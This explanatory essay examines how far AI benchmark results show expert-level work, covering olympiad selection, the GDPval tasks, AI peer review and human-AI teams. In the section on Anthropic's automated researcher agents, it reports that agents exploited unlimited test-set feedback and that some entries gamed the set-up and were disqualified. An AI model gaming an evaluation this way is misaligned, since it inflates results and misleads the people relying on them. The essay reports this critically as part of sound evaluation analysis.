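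The system scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. Fifty programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362 without any selector, enough for a gold medal. Because the grader keeps the best results, submitting 10,000 programs comes close to perfect selection. The system's own selector recovered 57 of the 206 points between a random choice and this score, or 28%. OpenAI reported both results and made clear that only the lower one followed the contest's submission limit. Still, a headline giving only the gold-medal score would have misled readers about how the system compared with the students.

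Later systems reached gold-medal scores under the normal limit. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions. Its much simpler selector submitted the programs on which the model had used the most computing. That August, another OpenAI system took part in the olympiad's online contest for AI, with the same time and submission limits as the students, and outscored all but five of the 330 human contestants. o1's score from 10,000 submissions was higher than it could achieve under the rules, but it correctly indicated that a system with better candidate programs or a better selector could reach gold.

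### When the oracle can be deployed

An oracle score fairly describes a system in use if the user has a reliable checker that takes little time or compute to run. Formal proof is the clearest case. The checker accepts essentially no wrong proofs, so f is zero and the formula gives 100% accuracy for accepted answers, however low the success rate is. The system can submit proofs until one passes, and the failed attempts don't matter to someone who needs the proof. The share of problems it solves in k attempts is exactly its pass@k.

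If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a proof is c/p. At $2 an attempt and a success rate of 0.1%, that is $2,000, which may be much less than a mathematician would charge for the same work. A fair comparison would also count the money spent on problems that the system never solves, since the user can't tell in advance which these are and may spend the whole budget on them.

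A reliable check helps even when it reports only that an attempt failed. Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents software projects made up of 20 successive requests, and the agents completed 51% of these projects on average. When the agents were told after each failed request only that it had failed, and were allowed one more try, they completed 59%. In practice, someone would have to supply that verdict by running the program or by writing tests good enough to replace the hidden ones.

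Even a perfect proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written in the formal language. If someone has translated the theorem wrongly, the system may find a valid proof of a different and perhaps trivial statement. A person who understands the mathematics still has to check the translation, but only once per problem, however many attempts the system makes.

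## What a higher score says about expert work

An AI system could beat well-chosen experts under fair conditions, without luck or an answer key, and still do their work worse than they do. A benchmark contains only some of the tasks in a line of work, and clients or colleagues may not judge the results as its graders do. To conclude that the system is better at the work, a reader has to take three steps:

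- from these tasks to similar tasks that the benchmark does not contain
- from similar tasks to the whole job
- from quality as graded to quality that matters.

A system that scores higher than professional translators on a set of news articles may still do worse on contracts. Even if it translates every kind of text well, it may not do the rest of a translator's job, such as asking clients what an ambiguous sentence means or turning down work it can't do properly. Graders who read only the translations may also prefer a fluent version to an accurate one.

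### Nine agents and two researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on a problem in AI safety. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had the agents study how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. A small model labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and a larger model learned from its labels. The measure is the share of a performance gap that a training method recovers:

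share recovered = (S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the weak model's score, S is the strong model's score after learning from the weak model, and C is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If W is 60% and C is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers 0.5 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. With the scores in the example, these results would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

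The human figure is a poor measure of what researchers can do. The two people tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. (Anthropic's August study of alignment failures did ask researchers for their own ideas.) Even at twelve hours a day, the two people would have worked only 168 hours between them in a week. The agents also started with the researchers' code for the earlier methods, and each was given a different broad direction to explore. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, agents without these directions recovered almost three times the human figure, or less than 0.69, so some of the lead came from human suggestions.

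The agents couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions for the test questions as often as they liked and see the share recovered each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set". Some agents trained a model with many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. An agent could also work out the right answer to a question by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the set-up. Even without them, 0.97 is the best of many scores on questions the agents used to guide their search, so it is probably somewhat inflated.

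Results on other data are a better guide to whether the methods work on similar tasks. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct, changing only the settings to suit the new data. The best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human figure for coding. The other recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on coding. That method relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

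The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training infrastructure. It improved the score by half a point, within the margin of error. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report says it was one that had recovered 0.78 on the chat task, so the researchers apparently did not run this test on the method that recovered 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect they got too little information from the larger model because they asked it only for a one-word choice between two answers. One unsuccessful trial doesn't show that the agents' methods fail on commercial models, but the claim that they work there remains unsupported.

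The agents found much better methods for this problem than the ones the two researchers had tuned. Their lead on the chat task is too large to be explained by selection, and the best method kept a clear lead on two other kinds of data. But the people and agents did not compete to find new methods, as "outperform human researchers" suggests. The agents also did only part of a researcher's job, since people chose the problem and devised the measure. Anthropic says the result does not make its models general-purpose alignment scientists, and that it deliberately picked a problem with a single objective measure of success.

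### Tasks drawn from 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total wages among those in which at least 60% of tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, are digital. There are 44 occupations in all, from film editors to real estate brokers.

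Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and matched them to a government list of what each occupation involves. Each task consists of a request, usually some files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or design. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. The 1,320 tasks take a professional seven hours each on average. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and uses these to compare models with experts. Five tasks are too few to show whether a model beats experts in any one occupation.

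For each comparison, another expert from the same occupation sees the request, the files and the unlabelled products, and ranks the products by quality. Each comparison takes over an hour. In the 2025 study, each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model. Two experts judging the same products agreed 71% of the time. Averaging over this many comparisons largely cancels out random disagreements, but it doesn't remove the effect of a preference that most graders share.

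The grading was not perfectly blind either. Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name, so graders may have guessed which product came from a model. That could have helped or hurt the models, depending on what the graders thought of AI.

OpenAI's headline figure is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. If the model and the expert each win 40% of comparisons and 20% are ties, the model's figure is 60%, even though the two are evenly matched. A score just above 50% can therefore mean that graders preferred the expert's work more often than the model's.

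In the 2025 study the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives much higher figures for models from 2026:

| Model | Wins or ties against experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

OpenAI did not report a GDPval result for the later GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes about that model's scores.

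At these levels, how ties are counted hardly matters. The expert's product was better in only 15.1% of the comparisons with GPT-5.5, so nearly 70% would have to be ties for the model to have won no more often than the expert. If OpenAI graded the newer models as it did the earlier ones, experts now usually prefer the model's work on tasks of this kind, or at least consider it as good as the expert's.

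### From the tasks to the job

GDPval's tasks leave out much of what the same professionals do. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software, or communication between people. They also put all the necessary context into the request, although in practice finding out what a client needs can take much of the effort. When they gave a model less context, its performance fell.

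The excluded work limits how much a model can increase a person's output. Suppose tasks like GDPval's fill 20 hours of a 40-hour week, a model does them instantly, and the person spends four hours checking the results. A week's work then takes 24 hours, so the person can produce about two thirds more. That is a large gain, but even a model whose work needed no checking could at most double the person's output unless something also sped up the other 20 hours.

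The win rate can also miss differences in quality that matter to an employer. It counts how often the model's work is better than the expert's but not by how much, so a slightly clumsy report and one with a ruinous error each count as one loss for the model. If a model beats an expert on nine reports but makes a ruinous error in the tenth, an employer might reasonably prefer the expert.

Presentation also affects the win rate. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first and stood out for layout and formatting, while GPT-5 stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly. Telling GPT-5 to check its work, including how its files looked, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Clients care how a document looks, but for a tax calculation, many would choose the more accurate model over the one that graders preferred overall.

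### AI reviews of research papers

Expert work is even harder to grade when the product is advice, as in peer review, where researchers suggest improvements to a colleague's paper and often help a journal's editor decide whether to publish it. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with 134 expert reviews of 124 papers. The experts wrote their reviews for rapidPeer, a service at Harvard that pays them to give authors detailed feedback before they submit a paper to a journal.

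This human baseline is demanding, since specialists chose the reviewers and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated their review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two sets of AI reviews, one with only the paper and the experts' instructions, and the other with a custom prompt and web search.

The main judge was another AI model, GPT-5.5. It compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons, with the other two depending on the order. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without having read the papers, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases.

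On a favourable reading, Claude now gives authors better feedback than well-paid experts do. AI judges may favour AI writing, so King and Worthington tested for this. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and when they compared only reviews of similar length. The editors did not know that a model had written one review in each pair. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs when it had the full paper.

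The AI reviews were also more accurate. An audit found 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of claims from the AI reviews written without web search (5.5%), compared with 152 in 956 for the human reviews (15.9%). This result is harder to dismiss than the judges' preferences, because a claim counted as an error only if the paper contained evidence against it.

A sceptic could argue that the judges rewarded reviews that look thorough, which may not be the most helpful ones. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, argues that AI models think alike, and that editors who have not read a paper closely can't judge a review's scientific depth. If Claude and GPT-5.5 share assumptions about what a good review should contain, changing a review's style would not remove the resulting bias. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports other criticisms, including that the sample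 contained few qualitative papers and that the editors may have lacked expertise in the papers' subjects.

Li also points out that journals usually require authors to answer every comment. A review with 30 minor points may look better than one with three important points, yet take the author weeks to answer and improve the paper less. This can happen even when the review has a low error rate, because all 30 points could be true.

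Authors are in a better position to judge, although they may favour whichever review asks less of them. Their verdicts are mixed. Li describes one study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. In a much larger trial at AAAI-26, an AI conference, each of 22,977 papers received an AI review as well as human ones. Surveyed authors preferred the AI review in more categories than they preferred the human ones, but said its main faults were weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and wordiness. Li concludes that AI reviews are generally not better when authors or reviewers judge them, which is hard to reconcile with the AAAI-26 result.

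There is good evidence that Claude's reviews contain fewer false statements than the experts' and seem more useful to a reader comparing the two. There is much weaker evidence that they improve papers, which King and Worthington did not measure. Researchers could test this by randomly giving authors either a human or an AI review, then having specialists compare the revised papers without knowing who had received which. Testing whether the reviews help editors decide what to publish would require another study, because rapidPeer asks its reviewers to help authors, not to judge whether a paper suits a particular journal.

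### Measuring people and AI together

An author who receives an AI review still decides which suggestions to follow. In uses like this, how well the person and the AI perform together matters more than which performs better alone. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should make such teams the main focus of evaluation. It proposes keeping tests of AI alone for quick screening, using simulated people during development, and running studies with real participants mainly when a system is close to release.

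The separate scores of an AI system and a person don't determine how well the two perform together. Suppose the system is right in 90 of 100 cases and the person in 70. When they work together and the person makes the final decision, the person corrects four of the system's ten errors but wrongly overrules it in 12 other cases. Together they get 82 cases right, which is more than the person alone but fewer than the system alone. A person who knew when to trust the system could bring the total above 90.

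Kulveit and colleagues cite two studies of people working with AI. In one, on how people assess medical evidence, teams of people and AI were more accurate than either alone. In the other, making an AI system as accurate as possible on its own reduced the team's performance, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong.

A proposed first benchmark would use real software problems from public projects to compare four conditions: a developer alone, AI alone, a developer working with AI in real time, and a developer and AI taking turns. Researchers would measure how many problems are solved in each condition, how long this takes, and whether developers are right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would also test the developers without AI before and after the experiment to see whether working with AI had changed their skills.

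Such studies are slow and expensive, and the results depend on how experienced the participants are with AI. Kulveit and colleagues think they are worth doing anyway, partly because they fear that contests between AI and people encourage developers to build systems that replace workers. Even if that fear is misplaced, a hospital considering MAI-DxO needs to know whether its doctors would diagnose better with it.

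*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 17 data science problems from six industries, such as predicting which insurance claims are fraudulent. Twenty-nine teams of people, who were free to use AI, competed for ten days. Three AI agents working alone would have ranked 9th, 10th and 11th. Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone, but the contest had no group of people who were required to work without AI, so it did not test whether the combination outperforms people alone.

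But the agents had only ten minutes per problem, so the top teams' lead may come more from having extra time than from human expertise. The contest also has no human-only score, because every team could use AI. Ninth place out of 29 does not show that the agents were better at data science than most teams, because many teams seem to have skipped most of the problems. A team scored zero on any problem it did not submit, and the median team's overall score was only 0.156 out of 1.

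### Why success in mathematics carried over

In mathematics, high benchmark scores have come with success on problems that professionals had failed to solve. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, though the two results may come from different versions of the test. The announcement also says the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

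Solving an open problem is stronger evidence about expert work than a benchmark score is, because no expert had solved the problem before. But successes alone do not show how often a model fails on such problems, and a model that helped with a solution may have done only part of the work.

Success on a test is more likely to carry over to expert work in mathematics because open problems are usually stated precisely, so a system can start with much the same information as it would on a test. The solution is also a large part of what mathematicians are trying to produce, whereas an adviser's report is useful only if it suits a particular client.

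Grading is also more reliable for open problems. FrontierMath requires only a final answer, so a lucky or badly justified answer could pass. Settling an open problem requires a proof, which other mathematicians or a formal proof checker can verify regardless of how well it is presented.

Even with a clear measure of success, a result may not hold in other settings. The agents in Anthropic's April experiment had such a measure, but a training method can work on one model and fail on another. A theorem remains true when someone applies it elsewhere. Software with a complete specification and thorough tests is similar, as long as it runs under the conditions the tests cover. Medical treatment is much less like mathematics, because patients differ and the results may take years to appear.

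Even in mathematics, solving problems is only part of the job. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, develop new concepts and explain results to one another. Solving a long-standing open problem does not show that an AI system can choose good questions, because people have already posed the problem and judged it worth solving. Evidence of that ability would have to come from elsewhere, such as how often mathematicians take up questions that AI systems have posed.
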